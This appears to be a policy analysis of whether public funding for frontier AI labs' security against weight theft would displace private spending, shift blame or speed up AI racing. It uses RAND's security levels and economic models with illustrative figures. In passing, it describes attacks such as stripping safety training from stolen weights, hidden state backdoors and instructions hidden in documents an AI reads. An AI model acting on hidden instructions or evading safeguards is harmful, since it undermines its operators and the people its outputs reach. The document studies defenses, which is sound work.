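# Moral hazard and crowding out when governments pay for AI lab security

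## The proposals for public money and the three objections to them

Frontier labs are the private companies that develop the most capable AI models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal those models, and since 2024 a number of researchers and former officials have proposed that the United States government pay for part of the labs' security against such theft, or supply it directly. In response, the labs might keep spending as much of their own money on security as they do now, or they might spend less. They might also leave the government to take the blame for a breach, or treat better protection as a reason to build dangerous models sooner.

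One element of the most detailed proposal would cost tens of billions of dollars on its own. If labs spend less on their own security as the government steps in, taxpayers could pay that much without the models becoming any harder to steal. Economists have studied similar problems for decades in charity, research grants, insurance and banking. There is almost no direct evidence about AI labs, because no government has yet run a security program for them on this scale.

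### What a thief would get

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on them because they embody nearly everything expensive about building a model: data, algorithms and computing power. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text.

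The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and earlier worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His group stripped the safety training out of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. A state that stole a far more capable model could do the same. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from labs, though he offered no evidence.

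RAND sorts defenses into five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks that are opportunistic and of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low priority |
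| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and by insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states rank highest |

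Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. RAND's benchmarks have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model, and nobody may plug an outside device into that network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier labs and government partners, keeps RAND's basic definition and begins to turn it into detailed controls.

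The security levels are based on expert judgment, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Anyone who pays for SL5 is therefore buying something whose value experts dispute, regardless of how the labs react.

### Why labs might stop short on their own

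The case for public money is that labs' commercial reason to protect their weights is too weak. A theft costs the lab less (the private loss) than it costs everyone, the lab included (the social loss). Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and society $20 billion. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points is then worth $100 million a year to the lab and $1 billion to society. If the measure costs $300 million a year, a lab that considers only its own finances will decline it.

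Sella Nevo gives a starker example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, adds that competition worsens the problem because a lab that is alone in spending heavily on security loses ground to its rivals. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take up about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. Even a much smaller share would be a serious handicap in a close race. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, calls the resulting underinvestment "a clear market failure".

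A separate argument has nothing to do with money. Some of what SL5 requires is not for sale. Ladish points out that professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, cannot legally plant spies on a client's staff or compromise its suppliers, as a hostile state would. Governments have people with experience of such operations. They can also investigate foreign agents and screen employees in ways that hiring law denies to companies. (Ladish does not want government to do the whole job: foreign hackers have breached government agencies too, and many of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies.)

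The two arguments support different kinds of help, and labs are more likely to cut back in response to one than the other. A lab can reduce its own security budget when it receives a grant, but government counterintelligence help would hardly replace any lab spending, because labs never had those powers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, while SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. If that is right, public money for SL3 or SL4 would go to measures that labs might well have bought anyway, while public money for SL5 would mostly go to measures they would not have bought on their own.

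### What the proposals contain

Nevo's plan is the most concrete. He proposes a national program over two to three years, which the White House would coordinate across defense, intelligence, energy and research agencies. Its parts are these:

- Research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to harden and rewrite software and to prove mathematically that code behaves as intended. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund tamper-resistant hardware, in some cases together with AI and chip companies.
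- Vetting. Federal agencies would design screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, if necessary with changes to employment law.
- Red-teaming, meaning mock attacks that expose weaknesses. Every quarter the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insider credentials. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly.
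- Counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to labs and speed up security clearances so that key employees could receive it.
- Data centers. After a feasibility study and small prototypes, the government would build full-scale SL5 facilities for "tens of billions" of dollars. It would own them and run them through partnerships, on the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

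Nevo presents all this as a way to create options. The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to require labs to use them, reward labs for using them, or let labs choose. A drawback of this flexibility is that he sets no condition on how much labs must keep spending themselves. He also does not discuss whether they would spend less.

Gekker and colleagues, writing for RAND, the security firm Irregular and other organizations, cover a wider range of payments: direct funding, co-funding, tax incentives, shared facilities, and government purchases that depend on verified security levels. They want to spare companies disproportionate costs for measures that mainly protect the nation, and they also call for independent audits. A 2026 IFP report recommends a smaller step, in which defense and intelligence agencies would agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them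 in a government facility.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about a partnership in which labs help governments assess hostile uses of AI, so most of the money it discusses would pay for that work and only incidentally protect weights. Its distinction between direct and indirect money is still useful. Direct money pays for services under contract, preferably long contracts that do not depend on each year's budget. Indirect money is the private investment that keeps labs at the frontier. Zelikow and colleagues argue that governments have an interest in this investment continuing because public revenue probably could not replace it. They add that governments that provide capital gain a say in how companies handle risk, and that no company should turn special public support into an unfair competitive advantage.

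In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that the government should treat security spending as a co-investment. He says this would strengthen the leading labs financially, which he counts as a benefit.

These proposals are not fully independent of one another. Nevo and Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on both the 2024 RAND study and the 2026 agenda. Jason Matheny, a co-author of the Zelikow paper, also co-wrote the interim version of the RAND study. Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits to labs and governments, and the agenda discloses that the firm could profit if governments adopt its recommendations. RAND put the paper through independent peer review for that reason. Because of these ties, the proposals' agreement is weak evidence that subsidies would work as intended, though the ties don't make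 the underlying argument wrong.

### Five forms of support

The proposals combine types of payment that would give labs quite different incentives. The last column of the table is the most useful for predicting what labs would do.

| Form | What the government provides | Where it appears | What happens to the lab's own incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum grant | A fixed amount of money or services, whatever the lab spends | Direct funding in Gekker and colleagues | An extra dollar of security still costs the lab a dollar |
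| Matching grant or tax credit | Money in proportion to the lab's own spending | Co-funding and tax incentives in Gekker and colleagues | An extra dollar of security costs the lab less than a dollar |
| In-kind support | Testing, intelligence or vetting | Nevo; Zelikow and colleagues | The lab may no longer need some things it used to buy |
| Government-owned facility | A secure data center that labs use | Nevo | The lab gives up control of the site but still looks after its own staff, code and offices |
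| Backstop | A promise to cover losses above some amount, or a legal cap on what the lab must pay | Only in weaker forms, such as safe harbors | Each dollar of security protects the lab from a smaller loss |

Some proposals don't fit neatly into one category. A government that agrees to buy AI services only from labs at a verified security level is paying for results, so the arrangement is closer to a matching grant than to a gift. A safe harbor, which Gekker and colleagues and Zelikow and colleagues both suggest, limits a company's legal liability if it has followed recognized good practice. It resembles a backstop, but it doesn't protect careless companies, as an unconditional backstop would.

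### Four terms

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for part of any loss. A driver with full damage cover on a rental car may squeeze it into a parking space he wouldn't try with his own car.

Crowding out occurs when public spending on something leads the recipient to spend less of its own money on it. Something similar can happen in a family when a student's grandmother starts sending $200 a month. If the parents then cut the student's allowance by $80, crowding out is 40 percent. If they cut it by $200, crowding out is full and the student is no better off.

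Additionality is whatever exists only because of the public money. When a city pays households to insulate their attics, the attics of people who had already booked a builder do not count as additional.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because protection has improved, as when a cyclist puts on a helmet and then rides faster downhill. Unlike the driver with the rental car, she would still bear the consequences of a crash herself, but she expects to be hurt less.

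### Three claims to test

Any one of the three objections to public money could be true while the others are false, but critics tend to raise them together, as a general suspicion that labs will take advantage.

One objection is that labs cut their own security budgets when they receive public support. Suppose a lab that would have spent $400 million on security receives a public grant of $200 million for it. If the lab then spends $320 million of its own money, crowding out is 40 percent and total security spending rises by $120 million. If it spends only $150 million, the total falls to $350 million, and the models are less well protected than they would have been without the grant.

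If a supported lab's own security spending falls, or grows more slowly than that of a similar lab without support, that would be evidence for the claim. Spending that keeps pace or grows faster would be evidence against it. A rising budget alone is weak evidence against the claim, because a fast-growing company's security budget may rise anyway. Any comparison will also be shaky because there are only a handful of frontier labs.

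Spending can also be a misleading measure of security. A lab that drops a mediocre private testing firm once the NSA starts running test attacks on its systems counts as a case of crowding out, though its security may have improved. Conversely, a lab that moves into a guarded public data center and then spends less on checking its own staff may have gained very little. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights and stresses that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Test results, where available, are therefore better evidence than budgets.

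The blame claim requires that outsiders such as courts, customers and legislators hold a lab less responsible for a breach when the government shared in its security, and that the lab foresees this and takes less care as a result. Comparing similar breaches at a government-supported company and an unsupported one would help test the first part. Lighter fines, fewer lawsuits or fewer lost customers for the supported company would be evidence for the claim, while equal or heavier penalties would count against it. Heavier penalties are quite possible if the public resents paying for a failure. Warning signs in the lab's behavior would include asking for legal immunity in return for joining a program and fixing known weaknesses more slowly afterward. Some of the shift in blame may be accurate, since the government is partly at fault if federal guards let a thief in.

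According to the racing claim, labs that receive security support develop or release powerful models faster. They could buy computing power with the money they no longer spend on security, and the financially stronger labs Arnold describes would have more to spend overall, including on speed. Support could also speed labs up through risk compensation. RAND notes that several labs have published policies that tie more dangerous models to stricter safeguards, including security. When the government supplies the security, labs have one less reason to wait under those policies.

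The racing claim would be supported if a lab started a training run or release soon after a publicly funded security improvement, and internal records showed that the improvement made the difference. General acceleration across the industry would not be evidence for the claim, since labs without support would be speeding up as well. The claim would be weaker if supported labs kept the same pace as the rest, and much weaker if they slowed down. A slowdown is plausible at SL5, where RAND expects isolating the weights and limiting access to reduce a lab's efficiency.

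## Economic models: when public money replaces a firm's own security spending

How much a lab would cut its own security spending when it receives public money depends on why it was spending in the first place. Economists usually assume that a firm buys security to avoid its own losses, and stops when another dollar of protection would save it less than a dollar. A small model based on little more than this assumption shows why a $150 million grant might add nothing to a lab's security, while a matching grant that costs the public the same amount adds a good deal.

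The numbers in the economic model are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much each additional dollar of security spending lowers the chance that a state steals a frontier AI model, or what such a theft would cost.

### A worked example

A lab spends x million dollars a year on security. Its yearly chance of a breach is p(x), and a breach costs it L. The lab chooses x so that its total cost, x + p(x)L, is as small as possible. Suppose that

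p(x) = 0.2 · exp(−x/100)

A lab with no security then has a 20 percent chance of a breach each year, and each additional $100 million spent on security cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. Suppose also that the private loss from a breach is $5 billion and the social loss is $50 billion.

The expected loss is the chance of a breach times its cost. On this curve, each additional million dollars of security cuts the expected loss by about 1 percent, so it is worth spending only while the lab's expected loss is above $100 million. With $5 billion at stake, the expected loss falls to $100 million when the chance of a breach is 2 percent, which requires spending 100 × ln 10, or about $230 million a year. Counting the full $50 billion, spending would be worthwhile up to about $461 million a year, which would cut the chance of a breach to 0.2 percent.

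| Arrangement ($ millions a year) | Lab's own outlay | Public cost | Total security spending | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 230 | 0 | 230 | 2% |
| Lump-sum grant of 100 | 130 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Lump-sum grant of 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| 50% match | 150 | 150 | 300 | 1% |
| Backstop for half the lab's loss | 161 | 100 on average | 161 | 4% |
| Best for society | – | – | 461 | 0.2% |

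The $100 million grant doesn't change what a breach would cost the lab or what the lab would pay for the next dollar of protection. The lab therefore still wants $230 million of protection and buys the remaining $130 million itself. Crowding out is full because the grant replaces an equal amount of the lab's own spending. With a $300 million grant, the lab spends nothing of its own, and its total protection rises by only $70 million.

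A 50 percent match has more effect because the lab now pays only half of each extra million. It keeps spending until its expected loss falls to $50 million, which means a 1 percent chance of a breach. The public pays $150 million for protection that would cost it $300 million as a grant. The saving is smaller for more ambitious targets. To raise total spending to $461 million by matching alone, the government would have to pay 90 percent, or $414 million.

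The backstop makes security worse because a lab that expects to lose only $2.5 billion in a breach stops investing in security once the annual chance of a breach falls to 4 percent. The government pays an average of $100 million a year, and society's expected annual loss doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, recounts a case from retail banking in the 1990s. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction. British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN, so they had less reason to invest in preventing fraud, and Britain had more fraud per person. This is consistent with the model's prediction, though a comparison of two countries is weak evidence.

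A shift in blame has the same effect as a backstop because it also lowers the lab's loss from a breach. Suppose the $100 million grant leads courts and customers to halve whatever penalty the lab would suffer after a breach. The lab then wants only $161 million of protection and pays for $61 million of it. Total spending falls by $69 million despite the $100 million of public money. If the penalty is halved under a 50 percent match instead, this exactly cancels the effect of the halved price, and total spending stays at $230 million. In this model, displacement alone can waste public money but can never push total spending below its starting point. Support can leave a lab less secure than before only if something also reduces what the lab stands to lose.

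The table also shows that a lab's own outlay is a poor guide to its security. The outlay falls from $230 million to $161 million with the backstop, $150 million with the match and $130 million with the smaller grant. But the chance of a breach doubles with the backstop, halves with the match and stays the same with the grant, so a researcher who saw only the outlay might wrongly conclude that the backstop did the least harm. By the usual definition, crowding out under the match is about 54 percent, because the lab's outlay falls by $80 million for $150 million of public money. The other $70 million adds to total security spending, which is why the lab ends up much better protected even though it cuts its own budget by a third.

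### The Gordon-Loeb model

The worked example is a version of a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. A set of information has a vulnerability v, the probability of a breach without further spending, and a breach costs the firm L. Spending a further z on security lowers the probability to s(z,v), and each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is [v − s(z,v)]L − z, which is greatest where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

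Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of curve, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss before the spending. In the worked example that ceiling is $368 million, and the lab spends $230 million. Mathematicians later extended the result to many more curves, and others found curves for which it fails. Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the model came from economic concepts "without using any data". The model is better for checking the logic of a subsidy than for predicting how much a lab will spend.

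Only some of the results above depend on the shape of the breach curve. If the chance of a breach is instead 0.2/(1 + x/100), a form that *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses in its example, security improves more slowly as spending rises. The lab then spends $216 million alone, $347 million with a 50 percent match and $124 million with the backstop. The match therefore has a larger effect, while the $100 million grant still adds nothing. A modest grant fully displaces the lab's own spending as long as public dollars buy what the lab would have bought and the lab can adjust its budget freely.

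### Firms with fixed budgets

It is doubtful that firms adjust their budgets this way. For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed and surveyed senior executives and studied breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. The interviews supported one part of the model, since executives gave little or no thought to losses that fall on others. But firms had trouble putting a dollar figure on future breaches, and the four companies raised their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. A lab that cannot estimate its losses from breaches cannot tell when another dollar of security spending would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses.

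Such a lab may give security a fixed share of its budget. The executives reported spending between 3 and 12 percent of their information technology budgets on security. Public money displaces none of a firm's own security spending while that share stays fixed. But Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm cannot raise its budget and already divides it well, a government incentive to divide it differently lowers the firm's security. A program that obliged a lab to move engineers from monitoring its networks to filling in federal paperwork might have this effect.

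The executives rated cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives as the measures most likely to make their firms spend more. Cost sharing and tax incentives fit the model, but direct grants do not, because the lab in the worked example spends less of its own money when it receives a grant. The firms may have wanted security projects they could not afford, in which case a grant would help. The executives may also have been naming what they would like to receive. Frontier labs can raise very large sums, so a shortage of cash is a less convincing reason to expect grants to increase their spending, but a lab that wants every spare dollar for computing power may still cap its security budget.

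### Protection that comes in large steps

The worked example lets the lab buy security a dollar at a time. RAND's security levels are closer to a series of large steps, since a half-built isolated network may be worth little. Suppose the next step above the lab's $230 million program costs a further $600 million a year and would cut the chance of a breach from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. This would reduce expected losses by $90 million a year for the lab and $900 million for society. The lab would not buy the step, even though it is worth more to society than it costs. Government funding for that step would therefore replace no private spending.

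This is the best economic argument for spending public money on SL5 rather than SL3, but it has a gap. The lab is still paying for the lower steps and might stop. Whether it does depends on how much protection the top step gives without them. If it gives none, a lab that cancels its own program goes back to a 20 percent chance of a theft and an expected loss of $1 billion, so it keeps paying its $230 million and displacement is zero. If the publicly funded step stops nine attacks in ten on its own, a lab that cancels its program faces a 2 percent chance of a theft and an expected loss of $100 million. Keeping the program would cost it $230 million plus a remaining expected loss of $10 million, so it cancels. The government has then spent $600 million, and the chance of a theft is still 2 percent, as it was before.

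RAND's account of the levels supports both versions. Independent layers of security can partly replace one another, so a lab that receives some may drop others. But a lab with an impregnable data center can still be attacked through its staff, because defenses against one category of attack don't replace defenses against another. A funder is safest paying for the highest level only as long as the lab maintains the lower ones.

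### Help that makes the lab's own spending more useful

Some public help raises the return on private security. Suppose a foreign service can reach the weights either through the network or through a recruited employee, and always takes the easier route. The lab can spend money on its network, with the same curve as before, but can do little about recruited employees, who give the service a 10 percent chance of success each year. Making the network safer than that would gain nothing, so the lab spends about $69 million, just enough to bring the network route down to 10 percent. If the government then vets staff and cuts the employee route to 1 percent, the network becomes the easier route, and the lab raises its own spending to $230 million. Crowding out is negative in this case, because public help has more than tripled private spending.

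A firm in the Gordon-Loeb model bases its security spending on how much the next dollar reduces its risk, whatever the overall level of that risk. In the example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, it is worth spending $3 million to protect a $100 million database when the chance of a breach is 80 percent, and $4 million when it is 60 percent. The first few dollars reduce the risk much more when it is higher, so further spending stops being worthwhile sooner. A public program that lowers a lab's risk can therefore make the lab want to spend either less or more of its own money on security.

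Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a similar link between finding weaknesses and fixing them. They study attacks that make a working AI system misbehave, such as instructions hidden in a document it reads, and do not model the theft of weights. In their model, protection builds up if testers keep finding unresolved weaknesses, the developer repairs what they find, and later updates don't undo the repairs. If there are N weaknesses and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given one, ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to fix them all with probability 1 − δ. For 100 weaknesses and 99 percent confidence, that comes to 185 rounds if ε is 5 percent and 47 rounds if it is 20 percent.

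Government red teams could supply that improvement in testing, but it would be worthless unless the lab made repairs. Free testing thus gives the lab more reason to pay for repair and less reason to keep its own testers. Labs may not always respond with more repair, however. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender chooses how much to invest before an attacker decides how hard to search. The defender sometimes funds both testing and repair, sometimes only one and sometimes neither, depending on their costs. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. That helps with a misbehaving chatbot but does little about stolen weights, because the thief keeps the copy.

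The survey by Gordon and colleagues is a reason for caution about these hopeful cases. The executives surveyed thought that technical assistance, shared information and faster security clearances would do little to make their firms spend more on security. Those firms faced a much wider range of attackers than foreign intelligence services, so the finding may not apply to frontier labs, but it does not support the idea that in-kind help reliably increases private spending.

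### Effort that the funder cannot see

Conditions can remove much of the displacement in the worked example. Suppose the government gives the lab $100 million and requires it to keep spending its own $230 million. The total rises to $330 million and the chance of a breach falls to about 0.7 percent. The lab would still accept, because its own spending plus its expected loss now comes to $267 million a year, compared with $330 million without the program. The government could in principle ask for more. The lab would agree to spend up to about $314 million of its own money before it did better by refusing the grant. A maintenance-of-effort rule also works well with a match. If the lab must keep its outlay at $230 million and the government matches it dollar for dollar, the total is $460 million, almost exactly the best amount for society. (That near-perfect fit is a coincidence of the numbers.)

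All of this assumes that the government can tell what the lab actually spends on security. A lab required to spend $230 million of its own money might relabel $100 million of ordinary computing work as security. It would then spend only $130 million on real security, and the government's $100 million would bring the total to $230 million, the same as with no condition. Displacement grows with the share of security spending that the funder cannot observe.

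Bengt Holmström gave the classic analysis of this problem in 1979. When one party pays an agent whose effort it cannot observe, it can only reward results. Because results depend partly on luck, tying pay to them exposes the agent to risk, but shielding the agent from bad luck weakens its reason to take care. Holmström showed that any signal that adds information about effort allows a better contract.

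Breaches are an especially poor signal of how well a lab protects itself, because a careless lab may go years without one and a determined state may still steal a careful lab's weights. Moore observes that firms find it hard to show that their security is good, while a breach readily confirms that it was poor. Nevo proposes quarterly attacks by government red teams, which would be a better signal than thefts if the funder uses the results when deciding what to pay.

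Sharing a facility creates moral hazard on both sides. Moore notes that cloud customers cannot observe their provider's security efforts and the provider cannot always observe theirs, so each may be tempted to slack. A government-owned data center housing a private lab's staff and code would be in much the same position. The guards could assume that the lab was checking its employees, and the lab could assume that the guards were controlling entry.

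A government that can observe security well enough to enforce conditions could instead require the higher level and pay nothing. In the worked example, a rule that forced the lab to spend $461 million would raise its yearly cost, including expected losses, from $330 million to $471 million. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) examines such rules in a model where one AI provider sells access to several competing companies. Its risk curve has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's, but it covers everyday errors such as toxic output and leaves out catastrophes. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of safer AI. A minimum standard raises its investment, but a strict one also cuts its profits and might drive it out of the market. A subsidy's advantage over a rule is that it avoids this danger, though the advantage is small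 for companies that can easily afford the rule.

### Insurance that charges for risk

Backstops look bad in the worked example because the lab pays nothing for its cover. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in 1972 that insurance's effect on prevention depends on how the insurance is priced. They distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, as a door lock does, from self-insurance, which lowers its size, as a sprinkler system does. Insurance tends to replace self-insurance because both limit the harm from a loss. It need not replace self-protection, as long as the premium falls when the customer becomes safer.

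Suppose the government covers half of the lab's $5 billion loss and charges a premium equal to its expected payout, recalculated whenever the lab's security changes. The lab then bears half of the risk directly and the other half through its premium. An extra dollar of protection saves the lab as much as it did without the cover, so the lab goes back to spending $230 million. With a flat premium or no premium, it spends $161 million.

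A safe harbor can do better still. If the government halves the lab's loss only when the lab spends at least $300 million of its own money, meeting the standard costs the lab about $325 million a year in spending and expected losses, compared with $330 million if it ignores the standard. The lab therefore raises its spending by $70 million to qualify, whereas the same relief without the condition would lower its spending by $69 million. Both the premium and the safe harbor depend on someone measuring security accurately, so they still face a version of Holmström's problem. Moore adds that moral hazard has not been a serious problem in cyber insurance so far, because the policies leave many of the harms uncovered.

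### Labs whose security depends on one another

So far we have considered a single lab. When one firm's weak security endangers another, a subsidy also changes the behavior of firms that don't receive it.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied two firms that can infect each other in 2003. According to the summary in Lelarge and Bolot's *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), either both firms invest or neither does, and each outcome can sustain itself. A firm that expects to catch its neighbor's infection anyway has little reason to protect itself. If public help leads one firm to invest, the other can then decide to invest as well, so public money displaces less private spending and may even increase it.

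Lelarge and Bolot extended the analysis to large networks of computers exposed to worms, where each owner decides whether to pay a fixed price for protection. If the protection is weak, meaning that it stops direct attacks but not infection from neighbors, the network can get stuck with nobody protected. Once enough owners adopt it, the rest follow. If the protection is perfect, each new adopter makes the network safer for the others, who then have less reason to pay.

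Between those extremes, improving a security product can reduce the number of people who use it. In one example, a worm infects 1 percent of unprotected computers directly, each computer has ten neighbors on average, and an infected neighbor passes the worm on half the time. With no protection, about 99 percent of computers end up infected. When the available product is mediocre, a large share of owners must use it to hold the worm back. When the product improves, a smaller share is enough, so some owners stop using it and rely on the others. A government that pays to develop better security tools could therefore lead firms it never funded to spend less on their own security.

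Hal Varian's 2004 classification is easier to apply to frontier labs than economic models of worms spreading through large office networks. If security depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the others free ride. If it depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everyone. If it depends on the best single effort, one party provides it. Frontier labs seem closest to the weakest-link case, because a state that wants a frontier model needs to steal from only one of several labs with similar models.

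If several labs hold equivalent models, a thief can target the least protected one, so public money for the best-protected lab would achieve little. Funding the least protected lab might encourage the others to spend more on their own security, because guarding a model is more worthwhile when a rival's equivalent has not already leaked. This reasoning is weaker if one lab is far ahead, because only its model would be worth the trouble of stealing.

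If labs paid for one another's security through a voluntary levy, with no public money, they might not reach the best level of security. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee that level, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case. A firm that stays out still gets much of the safety that the others pay for, so it won't agree to pay enough. One of the paper's two counterexamples is the weakest-link case. The result is a reason either to add outside money, so that the budget need not balance, or to make participation compulsory. It does not show that a subsidy would add more security than it displaced.

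Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about subsidies in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*. In their simulations, attackers and defenders copy the more successful strategies, and defenders choose between a cheap, weak defense and an expensive, strong one. A few committed defenders always use the strong one. Without a subsidy, too few others copy them to make the population secure, because the strong defense is expensive. When a subsidy removes the committed defenders' cost disadvantage, more defenders adopt the strong defense and fewer attacks succeed.

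The model assumes that subsidized defenders use the strong defense whatever happens, so they cannot take the money and cut back. The simulations by Bashir and colleagues are therefore relevant to whether other firms would imitate a well-protected lab, but they are not evidence about what the lab itself would do with a grant. Imitation is also doubtful when labs keep most of their security secret.

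### Attackers who choose their target

An attacker who finds one lab too well defended can try another. *Who Should Pay the Cost* (Wang, An and Chan, 2019) models a government that divides a fixed subsidy budget among firms. Each firm then decides whether to buy protection while an attacker decides which firm to attack. A firm receives its subsidy only if it invests, so the subsidy is more like a matching grant than an unconditional one.

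In the simplest version of their game, the attacker can attack only one firm. This example has four identical labs, again with invented figures, and leaves out infection between labs. Full protection costs each lab $300 million. An attack on an unprotected lab has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack costs the lab $5 billion, so the expected loss from an attack is $1 billion. If the attacker picks a lab at random, each has a 25 percent chance of being the target. Protection then saves a lab an expected $250 million, which is less than the $300 million it costs, so no lab buys it.

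If each of the four labs received a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million, all four would invest. The public would get $1.2 billion of protection for a little over $200 million, and the labs would pay the remaining sum of nearly $1 billion. A subsidy half that size would have no effect. Wang and colleagues found similar jumps in some of their simulations with 50 firms, where a small increase in the budget led many more firms to invest, though in other simulations the number rose smoothly. Displacement is therefore hard to predict from a pilot program, because a cautious first grant might fall just short of the amount needed to get labs to invest.

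The government could also pay the full $300 million for one lab. The attacker would then turn to the other three, each of which would have a one-in-three chance of being the target. Protection would save each an expected $333 million, more than it costs, so all three would buy their own. The unsubsidized labs would be worse off because the subsidy pushed the danger onto them, but the public would benefit from the increase in private spending. If those labs could not afford protection, the subsidy would only redirect the theft to one of them.

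Deflection has the opposite effect when there are few attackers. Wang and colleagues observe that firms are more reluctant to invest in security when their surroundings are safer, and a public program that deters attackers in general makes those surroundings safer. The effect also depends on how many operations an attacker can mount. If a state can attack every lab at once, it does not have to choose among them, so hardening one lab does not raise the risk to the rest. The groups that SL4 is meant to stop mount enough standard operations each year to try every frontier lab. Only the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop are scarce enough that an attacker must choose a target.

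## Race models: whether cheaper security speeds up AI development

A lab chooses how fast to develop AI as well as how well to protect it, and help with protection may change the pace of development. Public money for security could do this through four channels:

- Freed money. A lab that would have paid for its own security spends the savings on computing power.
- Requirements met sooner. A lab that had promised to hold back a model until its security was good enough can go ahead earlier.
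- A more valuable lead. Being ahead is worth more to a lab if no state can copy its model soon after training ends.
- More distant rivals. A rival that can no longer steal models falls further behind, so the leading labs may feel less pressure to hurry.

More distant rivals might slow development down. The other three channels would speed it up.

The mathematical models of AI races discussed here leave out theft. They deal with safety, meaning anything that lowers the chance that a lab's own AI causes a disaster for everyone, including the lab. The results apply to security if a theft would also harm everyone, for instance because the thief used the stolen AI to build weapons. They apply less well if the theft mainly gives a rival an advantage, because the rival then benefits. The numbers in these models come from scenarios and guesses, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than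 its size.

### Cheaper computing for safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A lab that puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety gets

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing power doubles the result. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster. Security may also get harder as performance rises, since a more capable model is likely to attract stronger attackers.

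The labs then enter a contest. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster. A disaster cancels the prize and costs each lab d. In the main version any lab can cause one, so the probability σ that nobody does is the product of every lab's s/(1 + s). If computing power costs r per unit, a lab's expected payoff is

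σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

Jensen and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no lab can gain by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same. When the labs are identical, cheaper computing makes them less safe if θ is greater than α/β and safer if it is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 1.5, and labs respond to a lower price by doubling both kinds of work. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by 1.41, but the extra performance divides them by 1.68, so the odds fall by 16 percent.

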